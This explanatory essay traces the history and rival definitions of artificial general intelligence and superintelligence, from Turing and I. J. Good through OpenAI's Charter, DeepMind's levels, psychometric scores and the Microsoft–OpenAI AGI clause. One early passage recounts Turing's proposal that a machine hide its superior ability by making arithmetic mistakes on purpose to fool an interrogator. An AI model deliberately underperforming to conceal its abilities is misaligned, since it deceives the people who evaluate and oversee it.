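# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the aim of making them benefit humanity

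## Where the terms come from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that can do the whole range of mental work that people do, whereas most software does one kind. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means a machine far better than people at nearly all of that work. Several of the world's largest technology companies want to build one or the other, and some promise that the result will benefit humanity.

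A superintelligence is far more capable than people, so a system can match human thinking without being one. For example, a program that did every desk job about as well as a competent office worker, and none of them better, would match human thinking, but nobody would call it a superintelligence. Newcomers will still often see AGI described as "a superintelligence that matches human thinking", which confuses the two levels.

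*DeepMind and Google*, an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, defines AGI more carefully as a program that performs intellectual tasks "as well as, or better than, a human". This definition sets a minimum at the human level but no maximum, so any superintelligence would count as AGI, but an AGI need not be superintelligent. The next sentence, though, predicts that AGI will make today's most advanced AIs "look like pocket calculators", which hardly fits an AI that only matches an office worker.

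### Before the phrase existed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game that made human performance the standard for machines. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

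The interrogator may ask about almost anything (Turing's own examples are a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem), so the game tests breadth. It gives no credit for being better than a person, and a machine well above the human level can win only by hiding its advantage. An interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and Turing's answer was that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the player has to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, though Turing may not have intended the error.

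Fifteen years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set a much higher standard. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must be general, and it must outperform the cleverest person at each intellectual activity by a wide margin. Bostrom (1997) later gave "superintelligence" much the same meaning, with "practically every field" in place of "all".

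Good was interested in this machine because it could design still better ones. He was also hopeful about it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, as jefftk (2026) points out in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. But Good said it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

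Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used "strong AI" for the philosophical claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things, so the term is not another point on this scale. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not dispute. To argue against strong AI, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching symbols to symbols. By following the rules, he writes answers that look just like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Critics replied that the whole system, man and rules together, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

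Whether or not his argument is correct, Searle uses "strong AI" to refer to understanding rather than a level of performance. He holds that two systems can give identical answers while only one of them understands, so no test of ability could settle whether a machine is strong AI in his sense.

### "Artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of the exact words "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud argued that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI would push rival states into an arms race in which each had reason to strike first. AI mattered to him because it could replace human workers and soldiers, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. In his view, this had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. He therefore defined advanced artificial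 general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems do not have to be conscious, so his definition does not depend on the answer to Searle's question.

Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" covers both thresholds, matching human intelligence and exceeding it. He didn't dwell on the gap between them because he thought a machine that could reason through a problem as a person does would already have other advantages. It would work without breaks and have immediate access to fast calculation and databases, and its owners could copy it without having to educate each copy for twenty years. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence", he concluded, "is thus probably to surpass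 human capability." He also doubted that real systems would stop at human equivalence.

This is a good argument, and probably the best excuse for the confusion over the word. But it concerns what would follow once a machine reasoned as well as a person, and it depends on the machine having no serious weakness elsewhere. Even if Gubrud is right that one level leads quickly to the other, a claim that a machine has reached the first is not yet evidence that it has reached the second.

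Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. Most AI researchers had by then turned to smaller goals. The founders of the field in the 1950s had hoped to simulate intelligence as a whole, but, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts, that aim proved elusive while programs for chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting improved. Such programs, which work in one domain at whatever level of skill, are called narrow AI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you still talked of building real thinking machines.

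Goertzel revived the term at a friend's suggestion. According to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". He knew the title was provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he conceded in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. The book came out a few years later (in 2005 by Goertzel's account), and he learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only after that. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th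 century, but it was coined some decades after the ambition it describes.

Goertzel had two objections to "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil already used. It implied that other AI was weak, which seemed a rude thing to call Deep Blue when it played chess so well, and Searle had already given the phrase another meaning. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word was imperfect, since no real system will ever be totally general, only more or less so.

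### Generality and performance

Goertzel distinguished the generality of an intelligence, which is the breadth of tasks it can handle, from its degree, or performance, which is how well it does each of them. This distinction makes most of the disputes about AGI easier to follow.

Musser contrasts a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any human being and does nothing else. A language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. The first ones were weak but general. They were barely articulate, but they would attempt a poem, a translation or a few lines of computer code if a user asked.

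Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that practice at predicting words produces broad abilities because predicting arbitrary text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. On this ground, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. One objection is that language and reasoning are separable in people, since brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts this about people but replies that language models have no such clean division.

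In this two-dimensional picture, AGI and superintelligence are equally broad but differ in height. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, likewise treats them as separate points on a continuum of general intelligence, with technical development between them.

Generality and performance are less independent than the calculator example suggests, because counting the tasks a system can handle requires deciding how well it must do a task for that task to count. The language models of 2020 were very general if a relevant attempt is enough, but barely general if the work has to be good enough to pay for. Current systems are also far above people at some tasks and below them at others (many writers call this "jagged"), so calling such a system "human-level" requires choosing how to average across tasks and which people to compare it with.

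### From a book title to a corporate aim

Legg later helped found DeepMind and continued to use the term there. According to JPT, his co-founder Demis Hassabis told a conference on San Francisco Bay in August 2010 that he meant to build AGI. Google later bought the company. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the same aim, though OpenAI has its own definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), David Krueger, chief executive of the organisation Evitable, adds Meta and Anthropic to the list. Anthropic fits less clearly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts programs that outperform people at a wide array of important tasks within a year or two, but other experts are the ones who would call this AGI. Some developers have named companies or divisions after a more ambitious goal, superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever left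 OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

These companies increasingly build agents, which are systems that work towards a goal over many steps with little human help, running code or operating a computer and checking the results as they go. To compare their systems, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores can rise quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered about a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026 the company's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection. But a benchmark measures performance only on the tasks it contains, so any claim of generality based on a score is an inference. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026),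 from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, lists tests from Turing's game onwards and concludes that none is generally accepted as a test for AGI.

The word "beneficial" came from people who expected such machines and worried about them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI. OpenAI, founded at the end of that year, later described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, gives the usual reason for applying the word to AGI in particular, which is that the conditions under which AGI begins will determine whether the superintelligence that develops from it benefits humanity.

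"Beneficial" and "aligned" mean different things, though people often confuse them. A system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, or the values it is meant to serve. It could faithfully do what its developer wants and still be bad for everyone else. Much of the early work on alignment drew on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them decided that advanced AI was among the most important problems to work on, so they needed definitions too.

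All this attention has not made the word more precise. The pioneers used AGI to mean a stage that machines would pass through, and Goertzel tells Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas says that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, and that others are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious, which is close to Searle's question again. Even Scienceline's careful introduction shifts between meanings in consecutive sentences, reporting that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans and that Krueger defines it as AI "able to do anything a human can".

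The difference began to matter a good deal in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither specified a definition or a test. Goertzel tried the new model and told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. If he is right, Astra is not a superintelligence. Whether it is AGI depends on what Goertzel can do that Astra can't, and he said it still lacked a creative spark.

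## AGI defined by what a system can do

Most definitions that might settle whether a system such as Astra is AGI are based on what the system can do, not how it does it. They fall into three families. Economic definitions compare machines with people at paid work, graded definitions rank systems on a scale of levels, and psychometric definitions use psychologists' tests of human intelligence. The same system can pass under one family and fail under another, usually because the definitions use different people and tasks for the comparison. Few definitions make that choice explicit.

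### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that can "outperform humans" at most work with economic value. Some parts of this definition are stricter than they look, and others are vaguer.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that works well only under supervision. A program that drafts excellent contracts, but only while a lawyer checks every clause, would not qualify. OpenAI does not say how long a system must be able to work alone.

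Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI must "outperform humans", so a program that only equalled competent office workers would not qualify. OpenAI does not specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones.

The Charter's wording for that work, "most economically valuable work", is the hardest phrase to apply, because "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages earned. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without realising that it is a machine. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. But those weights can change as AI takes over work. If a machine did all translation for almost nothing, translation would soon make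 up a much smaller share of total wages, so a count at current prices would give it less weight even though the machine did all of it. Any such count therefore needs a base year, which the Charter does not specify.

Read literally, the phrase also includes physical work, since builders and nurses are paid for what they do. In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI intends this, because the company shut its robotics division in 2021. The closure is some evidence about the company's plans, but it came three years after the Charter.

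Morris and colleagues like that the Charter's definition doesn't depend on how a system works and offers a way to measure progress. But they object that a system may have to be deployed before anyone can see its economic value, so legal or ethical barriers could stop a capable system from counting as AGI. This objection seems answerable, since a developer could try the system on a sample of real jobs without selling it. Their more serious objection is that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which most accounts include in general intelligence, have no well-defined price.

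### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues propose a scale instead of a single threshold. Its dimensions are performance and generality, the two that Goertzel separated. Performance runs from level 0 to level 5, and generality is either narrow or general.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
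| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | none |
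| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none (this would be superintelligence) |

A system counts as Competent AGI (level 2) if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. From this level upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is measured only against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

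The scale helps sort out other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived at level 1, Legg's older definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) at level 2, and OpenAI's Charter at level 4. If this is right, two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may be using definitions three levels apart. The Charter's placement is debatable, though, because if "humans" in the Charter means typical workers, a system slightly above the 50th percentile would outperform them.

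On this scheme, AGI requires what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a human doing everything to an AI acting entirely alone, so a very capable system would be no less an AGI if its developer chose to run it as a tool under close human control.

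Morris and colleagues deliberately left the scale unfinished. They give no list of tasks, and they "hesitate to specify" what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers could then easily show that a system is not AGI by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, but a conclusion that it is AGI would always be provisional and would depend on testers no longer finding failures that matter.

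Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality as well as performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, they objected that Morris and colleagues had made generality a yes-or-no property, and they proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters. The objection is fair, because the two-column table has no place for a system that is at the 90th percentile in law, medicine and programming but hopeless at everything else. Such a system is much less narrow than a chess program but still not general.

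### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to supply the missing task list in *A Definition of AGI*. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers this an advance on DeepMind's vague "wide range" of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities and count a total of 100 per cent as AGI.

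| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

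The tasks are mostly simple for people. To test storage, a tester might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday or the grocery list it heard earlier. Four of the ten retrieval points are for not making things up, and neither model earned any of them. The list excludes physical skills such as movement and touch, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring economic value.

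The "well-educated adult" is unusually knowledgeable. Many graduates could answer neither the sample question on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride nor the one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered every area they test, a much higher standard than having a college degree.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AGI has drawn little on psychologists' existing definition of general intelligence. They define it as "g", a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. A short test is therefore a fair guide to abilities it doesn't cover. The pattern seems much weaker in machines. GPT-5 has a perfect mark in mathematics but cannot remember yesterday, a combination that would be unusual in a person. Largely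 for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one at a time. But adding the ten scores together does not produce g, and the total hides the differences between them.

A system that is perfect in nine of the ten abilities but has no long-term memory storage scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90 per cent. It could answer a hard physics question and accept a correction, then make the same mistake in the next conversation. As an employee, it would start each day with no memory of its earlier work. Another system that scored 9 out of 10 in every ability would also get 90 per cent, and most employers would much prefer it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the 90 per cent example as a warning and recommend publishing the whole profile beside the score.

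### Penalising the gaps

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages that allow progressively less of this. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent instead of 27, and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent instead of 58 (a point above the total in the table).

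For the system with nine perfect abilities and no memory storage, the formula gives 90 per cent at p = 1, about 25 per cent at p = 0 and almost nothing at p = −1. The overall measure is about 38 per cent. That seems to describe the system better than 90 per cent does, but it depends heavily on how the formula handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been 63 per cent instead of 25. He suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no test result determines its size.

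Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results of roughly 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things on different scales and could be close by chance.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter standard that does not average across abilities. An agent's score in each family of tasks is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the agent reaches a given level only if its score in every family clears a threshold. A system that remembers nothing would fail at the memory threshold, and a high score in physics could not make up for it.

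These measures all give some people misleadingly low scores. A blind adult scores zero for visual processing. Even if she were perfect at everything else, she could get no more than 38 per cent on Fourati's measure, and she would fail any scheme with a threshold for vision. Yet nobody doubts that she is generally intelligent. Memory does seem to deserve more weight than sight, because a system that can't retain anything gets no better at any task, whereas blindness affects only some tasks. But that doesn't justify penalising every gap alike.

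Google DeepMind's more recent approach does without a single score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Morris, list ten faculties of their own. These include attention, metacognition and social cognition, but mathematics is not a separate faculty. They would give people and machines the same unpublished tasks and plot where the machine falls among the people on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They also think the tests needed for several faculties, including learning and attention, mostly don't exist yet. A profile is more informative than a score, but anyone who needs a yes or no still has to decide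 where to draw the line.

### Which people, which tasks, and at what cost

Fletcher and Khan observe that "human-level" in the companies' definitions can mean the level of the best human at a task, a randomly chosen one, the average, or even humanity as a whole. The choice of comparison group, or reference class, can determine whether the same machine qualifies. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In most countries the median member of that sample can't read Japanese, so even a mediocre program for translating Japanese into English would easily beat the median. Morris and colleagues would compare the program with people who have the skill, and it might come last. Burnell and colleagues reduce the problem by testing basic faculties instead of trained skills, although they admit that problem solving depends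 on the domain.

A Competent AGI must equal the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Because the comparison is task by task, it would have to be as good as the median lawyer at law, the median radiologist at reading scans and the median translator at translating. No human can do all of that, so the level that sounds most like an ordinary person requires more breadth than any individual has. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by excluding the "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people collectively know.

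Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the choice of tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim to have built AGI has no definite meaning until it specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He defines a system's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from the specified mix, and calls claims that leave out the mix "not false but undefined". Suppose a system succeeds at 95 per cent of short office tasks and 40 per cent of month-long projects. If four tasks in five are short, it succeeds 84 per cent of the time (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40). If four in five are long, it succeeds 51 per cent of the time. If AGI requires a success rate of 70 per cent, the system qualifies only with the first mix.

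His budget covers computing power, memory, practice examples, time and the use of outside tools. The better-known definitions handle these inconsistently. On tools, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including whatever is built into it, and give the human volunteers the same access to outside help. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard reliance on a search engine as a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness of the system's own memory.

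Speed also matters, because a system that books the right flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately for this reason, while Hendrycks and colleagues include it in the total as one of the ten abilities. The Charter does not mention cost. A system that did an accountant's work slightly better for ten times the salary would outperform the accountant, but no firm would use it.

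### Three hard cases

A system that scores 90 per cent but has no lasting memory is close to AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but falls short because they require 100. It should also fall short under Morris and colleagues' definition, since they treat learning new skills as a prerequisite for generality. But they leave open whether any particular task is compulsory, and if none is, a system could fail every test of lasting memory and still pass "most" tasks. Under the Charter, the answer depends on how much valuable work needs lasting memory. Plenty of paid work comes in pieces short enough to finish in one sitting, and software can keep notes for the system between sittings. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such substitutes will be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, and if most valuable work is of that kind, the system does not meet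 the Charter's definition.

Suppose a system does excellent work in every field but needs constant supervision because it stops at each step to wait for approval. It would not meet the Charter's definition, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues would count it as AGI because they grade autonomy separately. It could also get full marks on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, which are mostly short questions asked by a person and give planning only one point in a hundred. But if the supervisor is there to catch mistakes, those mistakes should count in the performance score. A tester who marks only the corrected work is measuring the system and its supervisor together.

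A system that does all desk work and no physical work would easily count as AGI under the definitions of Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately leave out physical abilities. Earlier writers included them. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also "grease a car", and a well-known later test asks a machine to go into a stranger's house and make coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. This change made AGI easier to achieve by definition, whereas sceptics are often accused of making the definition stricter whenever AI improves. The Charter, at least as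 written, still counts physical work. Under it, a system that does only desk work is AGI only if desk work makes up most economically valuable work, which again depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For almost seven years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause in their partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Charter already defined AGI, but the two companies could argue for years over what counted as "most economically valuable work".

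Their 2023 agreement apparently defined AGI more concretely. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion in total.

This makes sense as a commercial term, because it lets the investors earn their return before they lose their rights. But it does not work as a definition of AGI, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. It is also less precise than it looks. A system's ability to generate profits is a forecast until the profits arrive, and Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for the AI itself to generate them. They suggest that if ordinary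 sales count, the clause was really a time limit of perhaps ten years on Microsoft's rights.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its licence for models and products would run to 2032 regardless and would cover models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI would matter less than it once had.

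The panel addressed a conflict of interest. OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, regardless of what the technology could do. Fletcher and Khan worry that a threshold like this rewards postponement and vagueness about what systems can do. But the announcement did not specify a test for the panel to apply. In February 2026, the two companies said only that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

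Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI appear to have dropped the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030, under a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The statement does not mention AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, since declaring AGI could no longer end either the exclusivity or the payments, and both Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) draw it. In September, Brockman told the press that "we're there", referring to Astra. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI six months earlier, the declaration would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's share of the revenue at stake.

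### Whether evidence can settle the word

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about AI systems will not by itself end the dispute, because AGI behaves like an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced this idea for terms from politics, art and morality over which competent speakers disagree without end. People who understand such a term may agree on all the facts and still disagree about where it applies, because applying it partly means judging the thing, and they judge by different standards.

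Aguilera Briones's best example is the 2023 argument over whether an early version of GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. He also examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check it against several kinds of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels, psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills (François Chollet's approach). It could not be judged under an economic definition without data on machines replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and says that others need to repeat it, so this illustrates his argument more than it tests it.

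He does not claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, and he leaves open whether the rival parties recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the only existing example of general intelligence. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn quickly but plan badly.

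The natural reply is that nobody needs the one true meaning of AGI. The law lets people vote at 18 without settling what maturity is. Similarly, a developer or forecaster can define AGI for a particular purpose and then check whether a system meets that definition. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with precise ones made for a purpose, a method philosophers call explication. Aguilera Briones himself accepts the method and builds on it.

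The reply is correct and resolves much of the dispute. Once people say whether they mean level 1 or level 4, they no longer really disagree, and evidence can settle whether a system has reached either level. But meeting a stipulated definition supports conclusions only about what that definition covers. If OpenAI had passed the $100 billion test, Microsoft would have had to accept the result, but the test would have shown only that OpenAI was very profitable. The risk is that someone meets a convenient definition and then announces AGI without mentioning the definition, so that people assume whatever else the term suggests. Jensen Huang made his announcement without even a convenient definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, called it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question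 by corporate fiat".

Purposes also conflict, and Aguilera Briones is most persuasive on this point. He asks who writes a definition, who profits from the verdict and who may revise it. He says a company's definition deserves the suspicion people would have of a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, though the company's gain does not make the definition false. Governments face the same problem when their policies mention AGI. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible", so legislators would have to choose one. The companies with the most at stake have already written several. An independent judge would help, and the panel of October 2025 might have become one, but the arrangement lasted only six months.

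## AGI defined by how well a system learns

Under a definition based on performance, a skill that a system picked up in an afternoon counts as much as one that its developers spent ten years building in. Some researchers object that people are intelligent because they can cope with situations they have never met, so a definition of general intelligence should measure how well a system does that. The two best-known definitions of this kind are both mathematical. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter measure success across every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet, then at Google, proposed measuring how little a system needs in order to learn something new.

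### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses psychologists' definitions into one sentence, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then turns that sentence into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. Chess, exams and paid jobs all fit this format. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, sees the result and wins a dollar if it was right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. But they may be biased, and the agent isn't told, so it has to work this out from the results.

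Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

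There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument seems to have a gap, because even if simple environments are more probable, success in them doesn't necessarily matter more. Much of what people want from intelligence, such as cures for diseases, is complicated.

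In a toy case with three environments, agent A is excellent in the first and poor in the others, while agent B is fairly good in all three. Which agent scores higher depends on the weight given to each environment.

| Environment | A's score | B's score | Complexity and weight, first language | Complexity and weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
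| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **A 0.5125, B 0.525** | **A 0.481, B 0.4125** |

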